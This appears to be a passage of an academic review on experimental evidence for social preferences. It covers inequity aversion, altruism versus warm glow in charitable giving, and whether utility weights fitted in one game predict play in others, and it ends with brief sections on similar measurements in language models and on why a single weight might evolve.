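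Another weakness is that people in most of these games could be generous without reducing their own payoff. Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits found that 60% of the people they could classify maximised their own payoff first and considered the other player's only to break ties. Such people look like altruists when their own payoff is fixed, though their altruism weight is practically zero. Their preferences cannot explain why students gave up 2 marks in the variant of the envy game, or why 58% of people in an experiment by Alexander Kritikos and Friedel Bolle preferred 10 marks for themselves and 40 for another person to 20 for themselves and 10 for the other. *Preferences over Income Distributions* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2007) describes both studies.

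Students may also have thought more about the others because they didn't know their own role. When Engelmann and Strobel told choosers their role in advance, the share choosing the highest total fell from 60% to 50% in the poor game and from 40% to 33% in a tax game, but neither fall was significant.

### Economists and everyone else

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt object mainly that all of the Berlin students were studying economics or business. They repeated the poor game and the tax game with other groups, whose members knew their roles in advance.

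| Group | People | Poor game: highest total (A) | Poor game: smallest gaps (C) | Tax game: highest total (A) | Tax game: smallest gaps (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin economics and business students | 30 per game | 60% | 33% | 40% | 37% |
| Munich economics and business students | 109 | 58% | 28% | 66% | 23% |
| Munich students of other subjects | 83 | 25% | 54% | 27% | 58% |
| Zurich college students | 36 | 22% | 56% | Not played | Not played |
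| Zurich economics and business students | 58 | 53% | 31% | 53% | 31% |
| Other people in Zurich | 162 | 33% | 52% | 38% | 48% |

The last group consisted of 100 law and medical students and 62 bank and finance employees without a college education. The students and employees chose alike. With all the new data combined, economists were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to choose the smallest payoff gaps, and women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose them. People's position on a left-right political scale made no difference, even though it closely matched how they had voted.

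In their 2007 survey, Engelmann and Strobel reply that their students were in the second or third week of their first semester and had hardly had time to learn that a larger total payoff is desirable, so any difference must come from who chooses to study economics. This changes the explanation for the gap between economists and others, but the gap remains. A better reply is that Charness and Rabin's Berkeley subjects came from many disciplines and still cared more about the total payoff and the worst-off than about equality.

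Engelmann and Strobel also discuss a study by Linda Kamas and Anne Preston, who gave people ten three-person games. Economics majors were less inequity averse than others, apparently mainly because most of them were men. Among men, 38% consistently chose in line with Charness and Rabin's social-welfare preferences and 10% in line with inequity aversion, compared with 17% and 38% of women. But gender cannot explain the difference in Munich and Zurich, because Fehr and colleagues controlled for it.

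The two sides also disagree about whether these games apply to situations where players can affect each other. Fehr and colleagues suspect that people in such situations see each other as opponents and stop caring about the total. When they had economists play an ultimatum game first, the share choosing the highest total fell by 25 percentage points in the tax game and 15 in the poor game. Martin von der Twer later tried the same with an ultimatum game, an auction and a prisoner's dilemma, and found that playing any of them first raised the share slightly, but not significantly.

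### What inequity aversion still explains

The best evidence for inequity aversion in this dispute comes from non-economists' choices in the poor game. More than half of them lowered the richest person's payoff by 6 to raise another person's by 2, although both were already better off than the chooser. Concern for the worst-off cannot explain this choice, and concern for the total payoff would favor the opposite one.

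The other possible explanation is that the chooser cares more about the poorer of the other two people, as egocentric altruism suggests. To choose C, they would have to value a mark for that person at least three times as much as a mark for the richer one. Engelmann and Strobel say that a 2006 version of Cox and Sadiraj's model can accommodate this. The 2005 version cannot, because the strongest curvature it allows approaches that of a logarithm, and an altruist who adds up logarithms still prefers 14 and 5 to 8 and 7 (14 × 5 is larger than 8 × 7).

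Inequity aversion also explains better than altruism why people destroy money without having been provoked. In the ultimatum games by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, eight responders rejected an 8/2 split even when the proposer had no other option. They had no unkindness to punish, and an altruist would have accepted. But none of Charness and Rabin's 36 subjects rejected the same split when there was no proposer, so the motive may appear only in bargaining.

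A minority of inequity-averse people can strongly affect how a group behaves, as in Fehr and Schmidt's account of punishment. In *Motives for Giving*, Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed two classic public goods experiments, examining how each person responded to what others had contributed. The responses supported inequity aversion but gave little support to altruism, warm glow or reciprocity.

However, people who dislike inequality do not seem to have the stable values of α and β that the formula requires. In Kamas and Preston's study, 27% of people made choices in line with inequity aversion in all ten games. For about three-quarters of this group, no single pair of values fits all of a person's choices, because some choices require α to be larger than β and others require the opposite.

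Both sides now accept that people differ, but it is still unclear how many non-economists dislike inequality itself. An experimenter could find out by changing only the richest person's payoff. Suppose the chooser gets 4 and a second person gets 7 either way, and the chooser decides whether a third gets 8 or 14. Every kind of altruist, including one who cares mostly about the poor, prefers 14, while someone who dislikes being behind prefers 8. If most non-economists chose 14, their choices in the poor game would reflect concern for the poorer of the two. If they chose 8, they could be inequity averse or spiteful. The experimenter could separate these motives by letting them make a poorer person better off for free, which only the spiteful would refuse to do.

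### Whether giving responds to the good it does

Givers who do not care about payoff gaps may value what the recipient gets (altruism) or the act of giving (warm glow). If only the act matters, and it brings a fixed satisfaction, people should give as often when a gift does little good as when it does a lot.

In 1997, Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey used a public goods experiment to separate altruism from warm glow. Suppose that in a group of four, a token is worth r to its owner if kept and V to every member if contributed. A selfish player contributes when r is below V. A warm glow of g per token raises this cutoff to V + g, while an altruism weight of a on each other member's payoff raises it to V + 3aV. The increase from warm glow is the same for every V, but the increase from altruism grows with V. When V goes from 5 to 10, the cutoff goes from 7 to 12 if g = 2, and from 6.5 to 13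 if a = 0.1.

Palfrey and Prisbrey gave players new values of r from round to round, which let them estimate each player's cutoff. They found no significant altruism and a warm glow that was small on average and varied between people. Goeree and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps because their students saw small and large benefits side by side.

Outside public goods games, what a gift achieves can strongly affect how much people give. Engelmann and Strobel report an experiment by Pablo Brañas-Garza in which dictators could share €15 with three people in poor countries. Dictators who knew nothing about the recipients gave less than 9.5% of the money. They gave 62% when they knew the recipients were poor, and 82% when the money would arrive as medicine. These choices were hypothetical, and Brañas-Garza left out the 28% of participants who gave €10 or more in the first version. But when he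 ran the medicine version with real money, people gave 86%.

Even if giving depends on how much the recipient benefits, the motive could still be a warm glow that grows with the recipient's gain. The other two tests avoid this problem by changing who pays for the gain.

### Displacement when a charity has little and when it has plenty

A pure altruist who is taxed to fund a charity cuts their own gift by the full amount of the tax, so crowding out is complete. Warm glow makes it incomplete. In a laboratory, the experimenter collects the tax, and the charity cannot distort the measurement by doing less fundraising.

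Gary Bolton and Elena Katok compared dictators who started with $18 while the recipient had $2 with dictators who started with $15 while the recipient had $5. Shifting the $3 to the recipient reduced dictators' gifts by 74% of that amount. Pure altruism predicts 100% displacement, so they rejected it. Other laboratory estimates of displacement range from zero to 100%, and most are below 100%. Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston found both extremes in one study by changing how they described the tax that moved money to the recipient.

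Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie argue in *Why Do People Give?* (2017) that we cannot infer people's motives from a single figure of this kind. Displacement of 80% could come from someone who mostly cares about the charity and gets a little warm glow, or from someone who cares nothing about the charity and always gives away 80% of their money. The second person gives 80 cents less for each dollar the experimenter takes from them.

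A second measurement helps because displacement should depend on how much the charity already has. Suppose a donor maximises

U = (1 − v − w) × log x + v × log G + w × log d,

where x is the money they keep, G is the charity's total and d is their own gift. The weight v represents concern for the charity's total and w represents warm glow. When the charity has little, an extra dollar for it matters a lot, so the donor acts almost like a pure altruist. When it has plenty, an extra dollar hardly matters, and the warm glow becomes the main reason to give more.

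With v = 0.4 and w = 0.1, moving $6 from a donor who has $46 to a charity that has $4 reduces the donor's gift by about $5, so displacement is 84%. If the charity has $28 instead, the gift falls by only $3.40, and displacement is 57%.

To test this, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues needed a charity whose funds they controlled completely. They paired each of 85 University of Pittsburgh undergraduates with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. A foundation gave a fixed amount for the child's books, the student could add to it, and nobody else would contribute. The American Red Cross delivered the books. Each student made six decisions, each with different amounts of money, and only one decision counted. Students gave $20.82 on average.

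When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 and the student's money fell from $46 to $40, displacement was 97%, not significantly different from 100%. When the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34, with the same fall in the student's money, displacement was 82%, significantly below 100%. An experimenter who measured only the first case would have concluded that the students were pure altruists.

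The evidence that displacement fell is suggestive, with a one-sided test giving p = 0.07, above the usual 5% threshold. The results are clearer when the foundation gave more and the student's money stayed at $40. Students then cut their gifts by 64 cents for each extra dollar from the foundation at the low level and by 42 cents at the high level (p = 0.013).

The best-fitting weights for the whole group were 0.594 on the charity's total and 0.021 on warm glow, so warm glow was real but small. In separate estimates for each student, 37 had no warm glow, 33 had both motives and eight had only warm glow. The remaining seven could not be classified, mostly because they always gave everything or nothing. The group weights do not fit the data perfectly. Put into the formula, they imply that displacement falls from about 98% to about 90%, a smaller fall than Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues measured.

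Even a small warm glow can be the main reason to give when a charity is well funded. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimate that it is practically the only reason for a student with $40 to give another dollar once others have given more than about $62. This would help explain why large charities still have many donors. However, the design probably favours altruism because each student, unlike most donors, was the only person who could add to the books for one particular child.

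### Gifts that change nothing

The most direct test for warm glow is to let people give when their gifts don't change how much the recipient gets. In *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, Crumpler and Grossman (2008) let participants give part of $10 to a charity of their choice. The experimenter topped up each gift so that the charity always received $10 in total, which left a pure altruist no reason to give. About 57% of participants gave something, and the average gift was 20% of their money.

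This 20% is about what dictators give when their gifts do reach someone, so altruism seems to explain little of their giving, though part of the 20% could be error. The selfish but imprecise dictators who give away $2 out of $10 by mistake would give just as much here, and 68% of them would give something. Some participants may also not have understood that their gift made no difference.

The gifts also saved the experimenter money, so they did benefit someone. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) addresses this by adding a version in which the experimenters are the recipients. The amount people give in this version estimates their generosity toward the experimenters, and it should also include much of the error. Only giving beyond that amount is good evidence of a warm glow from donating to charity.

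Crumpler and Grossman's result is also hard to reconcile with the one from Pittsburgh, so the size of the warm glow is much less certain than its existence. If the charity's total is fixed, the formula with v and w implies that a donor gives away w/(1 − v) of their money. With the Pittsburgh weights, that is about 5%, a quarter of what Crumpler and Grossman's participants gave. Differences in the charitable causes and the participants may explain some of this gap, as may averaging over very different students.

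Paying for only some decisions is another way to detect warm glow. If a choice has a one in ten chance of counting, its expected cost and its expected benefit to others both fall by nine-tenths, so a person who values outcomes should choose as before. Someone who enjoys choosing generously gets the same pleasure for a tenth of the expected cost. Dale Stahl and Ernan Haruvy had people make decisions in 15 games, then chose one game and one dictator to count. People were very generous. But when the dictator knew their role from the start and played a single game with $20 and five recipients, 83% kept at least three-quarters of the money.

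People who played one game without yet knowing their role gave an intermediate amount. This suggests that the low price of generosity explains part of the difference and imagining being the recipient explains another part. Many experiments in this literature pay for only one of several decisions, so they may overstate how much people give when every decision is paid.

Nicholas Bardsley's results are a problem for any theory in which only outcomes matter. In his experiment, dictators had £10 and recipients £5. Some dictators could give money, and others could only take it. If only outcomes mattered, a person who would give should not take, yet the share of dictators who gave was significantly larger than the share who refrained from taking. Engelmann and Strobel point out that about 45% made the most selfish choice in both versions, so the inconsistency comes mainly from people in the middle,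 who may be looking for a compromise within whatever range the experimenter offers. A warm glow from giving fits this pattern if refusing to take brings no such glow.

Testing the same people with the same charity under all these conditions would show much more clearly how large the warm glow is and how much of it is really error. Each person would make an ordinary gift, a gift that changes nothing and a gift to the experimenters, and every decision would count. The foundation should also contribute far more than $34. If it gave $100, a person with $40 and the Pittsburgh weights would still give about $4, while a pure altruist with the same concern for the charity would give nothing. If people gave nothing at that point, most of what Crumpler and Grossman observed would have to be confusion, error or kindness to the experimenter.

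## Whether a weight fitted in one game predicts play in another

A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 acts on an altruism weight below −1/4. A dictator who splits $10 evenly with a stranger acts on a weight of about 1. The same person might do both, and a researcher who fits a separate weight to each game can match both choices perfectly. But those weights only restate what the person did. A weight fitted in one game explains behaviour if it predicts choices in another.

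A weight fitted in one game can predict play in another for a group, for particular people, or for the same people at a later date, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose 40 of 100 people reject low offers in the ultimatum game, and a fitted model implies that these same people will refuse to contribute to a public good. If 40 people refuse, the model gets the number exactly right. But if the two choices are unrelated, only about 16 of those 40 will be people who rejected low offers. Levine's successful predictions, and those of Fehr and Schmidt, were for groups, because they compared experiments with different participants.

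### The same people in four games

*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) tests whether inequity aversion also predicts individuals' choices. In the experiment, 72 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played four games. They learned nothing about each other's choices until the end, when one randomly drawn game counted for money.

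Two of the games measured α, the dislike of being behind, and β, the dislike of being ahead. In an ultimatum game over £20, each student stated which offers they would accept. Someone who accepts £5 but rejects £4 has an α of about 0.41. In a modified dictator game, each student made 21 choices between two options. One option always gave the student £20 and the other person nothing, while the second gave both the same amount, which ranged from £0 to £20. Someone who starts to prefer the equal payoff at £12 each has a β of about 0.43. Eleven students switched back and forth in ways that fit no single value, and excluding them left 61.

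The other games were a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and a two-player public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned £14 each, two defectors earned £10 each, and a lone defector earned £17 while the cooperator earned £7. Defecting on a cooperator earns £3 more and puts the defector £10 ahead, so only students with a β below 0.3 should do it. In the public goods game, each player had £10, and every £1 contributed paid 70p to each player.

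| Choice | Who should make it | Number predicted | Number who did | Among those predicted | Among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect on a first mover who cooperated | β below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

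In the first three rows, the number of students who made the choice doesn't differ significantly from the number predicted. But students whose α or β predicted the choice were hardly more likely than the others to make it. Most students with a β too low to predict any contribution still contributed. In the last row, by contrast, the model badly underestimates how many people defect on a cooperator, but students with a low β did so more often than the others (80% against 54%).

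The group results are also weaker than they look. With only 61 students, a prediction that is off by nine students still counts as a success. The first two predictions also allow students to hold almost any beliefs about the other player, since students with a low β might offer half because they fear rejection, and students with a high β might contribute nothing if they expect the other player to do the same. When Blanco and colleagues assumed instead that students knew the true distribution of α and β, the model implied that nobody would contribute to the public good, but 44 students did.

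Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that people who strongly dislike being behind also tend to dislike being ahead, and that nobody dislikes being ahead more than being behind. Among these students, the correlation between α (dislike of being behind) and β (dislike of being ahead) was −0.03, and 23 of the 61 had a β larger than their α.

### How large the weights are

Averages are more repeatable than individual values. The single pair of values that best fits all the Royal Holloway choices is α = 0.91 and β = 0.38, and the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt chose has averages of 0.85 and 0.315. In a set of bargaining games, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt estimated an α of 0.86 but needed two values of β, 0.66 for proposers and 0.12 for responders. The dislike of being ahead, β, seems to depend on a player's role even within one experiment.

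People differ widely around these averages. Nine of the 61 students accepted every offer, including an offer of nothing, and eight accepted only offers of half or more, which implies an α of at least 4.5. Six showed no dislike of being ahead, and two preferred both players getting nothing to getting £20 themselves.

The students' choices were related across games, however. Those who returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also tended to make higher offers in the ultimatum game (a correlation of 0.49), to cooperate as first movers (0.43) and to contribute more to the public good (0.41). Nine students offered half, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half their money, while eleven did none of these things. Inequity aversion does not easily explain the consistent cooperators, because someone who fears being behind should be reluctant to cooperate first. Blanco and colleagues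 suspect that these students follow a norm of cooperating with others and expecting the same in return.

They conclude that the formula with α and β can represent different motives in different games, such as a dislike of unequal payoffs in the dictator game and a wish to return kindness in the prisoner's dilemma. If people with one strong motive don't necessarily have the other, the formula can fit each group's play and still predict individuals' choices poorly. A model fitted in one game should then predict well only in games that bring out the same motives, and a researcher can't easily tell in advance which games those are.

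### Three types, measured twice

One switching point in one game is weak evidence about a person. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, asked students in Zurich to make 117 choices between two divisions of money, and to make the same choices again three months later. In a third of the choices, the other player had done nothing beforehand. In the rest, the other player had first passed up another division, and doing so either helped or harmed the student. In one example, the student could take 1,050 points and leave the other player 270, or take 690 and leave 390. The other player had passed up a division of 550 for the student and 530 for themselves, so offering this choice was kind.

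Of the 174 students who returned, 14 had chosen too erratically for the researchers to estimate anything. A mixture model sorted the other 160 into three types. The table gives their altruism weights at the first session, before any kindness or unkindness.

| Type | Share of students | Altruism weight when ahead | Altruism weight when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
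| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | Not significantly different from 0 | Strongly negative |

Kind treatment raised the strong altruists' weights to 1.59 when ahead and 0.45 when behind. Bruhin and colleagues also report that the third type would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from a richer player. That figure is probably too high, because under their own formula the choices could not measure a willingness to pay above 75 cents.

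No selfish type emerged, but a moderate altruist can still play as a selfish person would. One with a weight of 0.15 always defects in the 5-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma, because that weight is below the lower threshold of 1/4. Earlier studies often classified about half of people as selfish, probably because participants had few chances to help someone at very low cost.

Types were fairly stable over time. After three months, 76% of the students fell into the same type as before, compared with about 42% expected by chance if the types had shares of 50%, 40% and 10%. The least stable type was students who dislike being behind, as only 56.5% of those in it at the second session had been in it at the first. The students faced the same questions in the same format both times, so the result shows that the measurement is repeatable but doesn't show that it carries over to other games.

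To test that, Bruhin and colleagues used the types to predict choices in ten trust games. If the first player trusted the second, the second could keep 1,200 points and leave the first with nothing, or give up some points so that the first got 900. The number of points the second player had to give up rose from 0 to 900 across the ten games. Personality, cognitive ability and demographic facts together explained 5.9% of the variation in the students' choices. Adding the predictions for each student's type raised this to 34.9%. Adding separate estimates for each of the 160 students raised it only to 37.4%.

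Part of the jump to 34.9% arises because everyone is less honest when honesty costs more, and the predictions take account of that price, which a personality score can't do. The comparison between types and individuals is more informative. Predictions from four numbers for each of three types were nearly as accurate as predictions from four numbers for each of 160 people, so most of the extra detail in the individual estimates was either noise or irrelevant to the new games.

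Where the types predicted play wrongly, the students responded more strongly to how the other player had treated them than the original 117 choices suggested. With a weight of 0.15, moderate altruists should have paid at most 135 points so that the other player got 900, but they often paid more. Students who disliked being behind should never have repaid trust, yet they did so about as often as the moderate altruists. In two further games, students could pay 10 points to raise or lower the other player's payoff by 100. According to their fitted weights, neither kind of altruist should have punished the other player, but both did after an unfair choice.

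### What players expect

A person with a stable weight can still play two games differently if they expect different behaviour from the other players. In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) therefore asked 96 Zurich students for their beliefs as well as their choices. Each student chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move. A lone defector earned 50, two cooperators earned 30 each, two defectors earned 10 each, and a lone cooperator earned 5.

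As second movers, 45 students always defected, 36 copied the first mover, 9 always cooperated and 6 did the opposite of the first mover. Of those who copied, 92% cooperated when moving first, compared with 29% of those who always defected. This gap need not reflect a difference in generosity, because the two groups also expected different replies. On average, the students who copied thought that 67% of others would return cooperation and 12% would cooperate with a defector, while those who always defected expected 35% and 21%. Given these average beliefs, a selfish first mover should cooperate in the first group, for an expected 21.75 against 14.8 from defecting, and defect in the second, for an expected 18.4 against 13.75 from cooperating.

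People tend to assume that others are like them, which may be why α failed to predict first moves at Royal Holloway. Someone who dislikes being exploited has a reason to defect, but if they would return cooperation themselves, they may also think exploitation is unlikely.

The second movers' replies don't depend on beliefs, so they allow a rough test of whether weights carry over from one study to another. Cooperating with a cooperator in this game gives up 20 to bring the other player 25, which requires a weight of at least 0.8. Cooperating with a defector gives up 5 to bring them 40, which requires at least 0.125. Strong altruists, whose weights in these two cases are 0.86 and 0.19, should do both, so about 40% of students should cooperate in each case. The actual rates were 47% after cooperation and 16% after defection. The first prediction is close, and the second would be closer if defection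 made strong altruists a little less generous.

### Six utility functions and a Kantian motive

Miettinen and colleagues used the same 96 students to compare six utility functions. A student counted as a hit for a function if some allowed parameter values made all of that student's choices optimal, given the student's beliefs. The students fell into eight groups, one for each combination of choices, and everyone in a group had to share the same parameter values.

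| Utility function | Free parameters | Share of students it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 28% |
| Fixed altruism weight | 1 | 44% |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 60% |
| Separate weights when ahead and behind | 2 | 82% |
| The same with reciprocity | 3 | 83% |
| Kantian morality | 1 | 83% |

The Kantian motive comes from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull. A player with this motive partly asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. If m is the strength of the motive, the player maximises

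U = (1 − m) × (own payoff given what the other player does) + m × (own payoff if the other player did the same).

In the 5-3-1-0 game, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − m) + 1 × m, or 5 − 4m, so the player cooperates when m is at least 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth 1, so the player cooperates when m is at least 1/3. Players with m between 1/3 and 1/2 do the opposite of what they expect the other player to do, as altruists with medium weights do.

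Altruism and Kantian morality can lead to different choices in the exam game. Two students who care about each other can both end up not studying because neither wants to make the other look bad. A Kantian studies regardless of what the other student does, because each would get 2 if both studied and 0 if neither did. The Kantian motive requires no concern for the other person, since both terms in its formula count only the player's own payoff.

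A flexible function can more easily achieve a high hit rate. A function that allowed every possible combination of choices and beliefs would fit all 96 students but predict nothing. Miettinen and colleagues therefore also subtracted from each function's hit rate the share of possible observations it would count as hits, and ran maximum likelihood comparisons with a penalty for extra parameters. Across eight such comparisons, functions with separate weights for being ahead and behind were usually among the best, with or without reciprocity, though the Kantian motive or inequity aversion sometimes performed better.

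Dropping Fehr and Schmidt's rule that β can't exceed α raises the share of students whose choices inequity aversion fits from 60% to 79%, and over a third of the students at Royal Holloway broke the rule. But all of these figures come from fitting functions to the same choices the functions are meant to explain. They show which functions can describe play in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, but we can't tell from them whether the fitted values would hold in a different game.

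### Context or noise

When a weight fitted in one game fails to predict play in another, the person may care more about others in one game than in the other, or may have a stable weight that the researcher measured badly. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. If two traits have a true correlation of 0.5, and repeated measurements of each trait also correlate at 0.5, the expected correlation between single measurements of the two traits is only 0.25. With 61 people, a correlation must be about that large to be statistically significant, so Blanco and colleagues could easily have missed a real link like this.

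The Zurich results also suggest that individual estimates are noisy. If estimates from 117 choices per person predict play barely better than three types do, estimates from a single switching point must contain a lot of random error.

But noise can't explain all of the Royal Holloway results. Each reply in the prisoner's dilemma was a single yes-or-no choice, a very coarse measure, yet these replies still correlated with behaviour in all the other games. Random error also pulls choices toward an even split. The model predicted that 20 of 61 students would defect on a cooperator, and error could have raised that number toward 30, but not to the 38 observed.

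The errors in the Zurich predictions are also too systematic to be noise. Altruists punished unfairness when their fitted weights implied they never would, and all three types repaid trust. More data on the original 117 choices would make the estimates of the weights more precise, but the predictions would still be wrong in the same ways.

Small changes in the options can also have large effects. In an experiment by Werner Güth, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, which Bruhin and colleagues cite, proposers in a small ultimatum game could keep 17 and offer 3, or choose an alternative split. 71% chose the alternative when it was 10 each, but only 33% did when it was 9 for the proposer and 11 for the responder. In both cases, each unit the proposer gives up goes to the responder, so proposers who have a fixed altruism weight and expect every offer to be accepted should make the same choice. Proposers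 may have feared more rejections when an equal split was available, but a special liking for exact equality is at least as plausible.

Bruhin and colleagues may have found no type that dislikes both being ahead and being behind because none of their choices between two divisions included an equal one. In a German survey of 3,500 people by Rudolf Kerschbamer and Daniel Müller, about two-thirds disliked both. But the survey covered a much broader population than university students, so the format of the choices may not explain the whole gap.

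Noise limits how well any weight can predict a particular person's choices, while context shifts the choices of whole groups in ways that better measurement won't fix. An experimenter could estimate the size of each effect by having people play every game twice, some weeks apart. Suppose choices in different games correlate at 0.3. If choices in the same game correlate at 0.8, correcting for noise raises the 0.3 only to about 0.38, and context is the main problem. If choices in the same game correlate at only 0.4, the corrected figure is 0.75, and noise caused most of the failure to predict.

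### The same question for language models

Researchers have begun to fit similar utility functions to the choices of large language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a function with weights on the model's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It estimates these weights together with the model's planning limits and the precision of its choices, so that poor planning would not be mistaken for selfishness. Under 24 persona descriptions with different priorities, the language models played a public goods game, a game in which a group risks losses from a collective danger, and a game about sharing a limited resource.

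Weights estimated from 15 standard preference tests did not consistently predict play in the three dilemmas, but models fitted in one dilemma retained some predictive value in the others. The shared persona descriptions can't fully explain this, because the language models also had personas in the preference tests. As with humans, measurements carried over better between similar situations, although the reasons they fail to carry over may be quite different for language models.

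In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instead of fitting a weight to its choices. They found a pattern of activity that separated generous from selfish play in the dictator game, then strengthened or weakened it in other games. In the trust game, strengthening it raised the average investment from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2%, and weakening it lowered the average to 2.8%. But strengthening it also made the model demand higher offers as a responder in the ultimatum game. A higher altruism weight should make a responder accept lower offers, so the pattern seems closer to a concern for fairness than to altruism.

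### Why one weight might evolve at all

A person could do better in each game with a separate rule for that game than with a single weight applied to all of them. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton argue that a general utility function can still do better overall, because many separate rules take more effort to learn and use.

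In some models, evolution selects preferences instead of actions. Suppose two players choose efforts x and y, and the first earns x × (1 + ey − x), where e is how much the other's effort helps. The second player's payoff has the same form. If e is 1/2, two selfish players choose an effort of 2/3 and earn about 0.444 each. Two players with an altruism weight of 1/3 choose 3/4 and earn about 0.469 each. Altruism benefits a player because each player knows the other's weight. Someone known to be altruistic will put in more effort, which makes it worthwhile for the other player to put in more too. The stable weight is e/(2 − e), which is positive when effort helps the other player and negative when it hurts them.

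This result depends on players always choosing what is best given their preferences. When DiGiovanni and colleagues also allow players who commit to a fixed action, altruistic preferences are no longer the only stable outcome. If working out the best action carries a larger penalty than following a fixed rule, the only stable strategy in a single game is to take the action selfish players would choose.

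With many games, the penalties can favour the utility function. Suppose each fixed rule carries a penalty of 0.01, while maximising a utility function carries a penalty of 0.1 plus 0.01 for its one weight. In a single game, the penalty is 0.01 for the rule and 0.11 for the utility function. In 20 games, with one rule per game, the total is 0.20 for the rules and still 0.11 for the utility function. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' numerical experiments, a large enough penalty on parameters that apply to only one game led the population to altruistic or spiteful preferences, whose strength depended on the mix of games.

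On this account, a person's weight is a compromise between different kinds of games. If e is 1/2 in some games and −1 in others, the best weights are 1/3 and −1/3, and any single weight will be wrong for at least one kind of game. If this account is right, people's choices in different games should be related, but a weight fitted in one game need not fit another exactly. The account also assumes that players know each other's preferences. Anonymous strangers in a laboratory don't, so it can explain their generosity only if they treat strangers in ways that benefited them among people who knew them.
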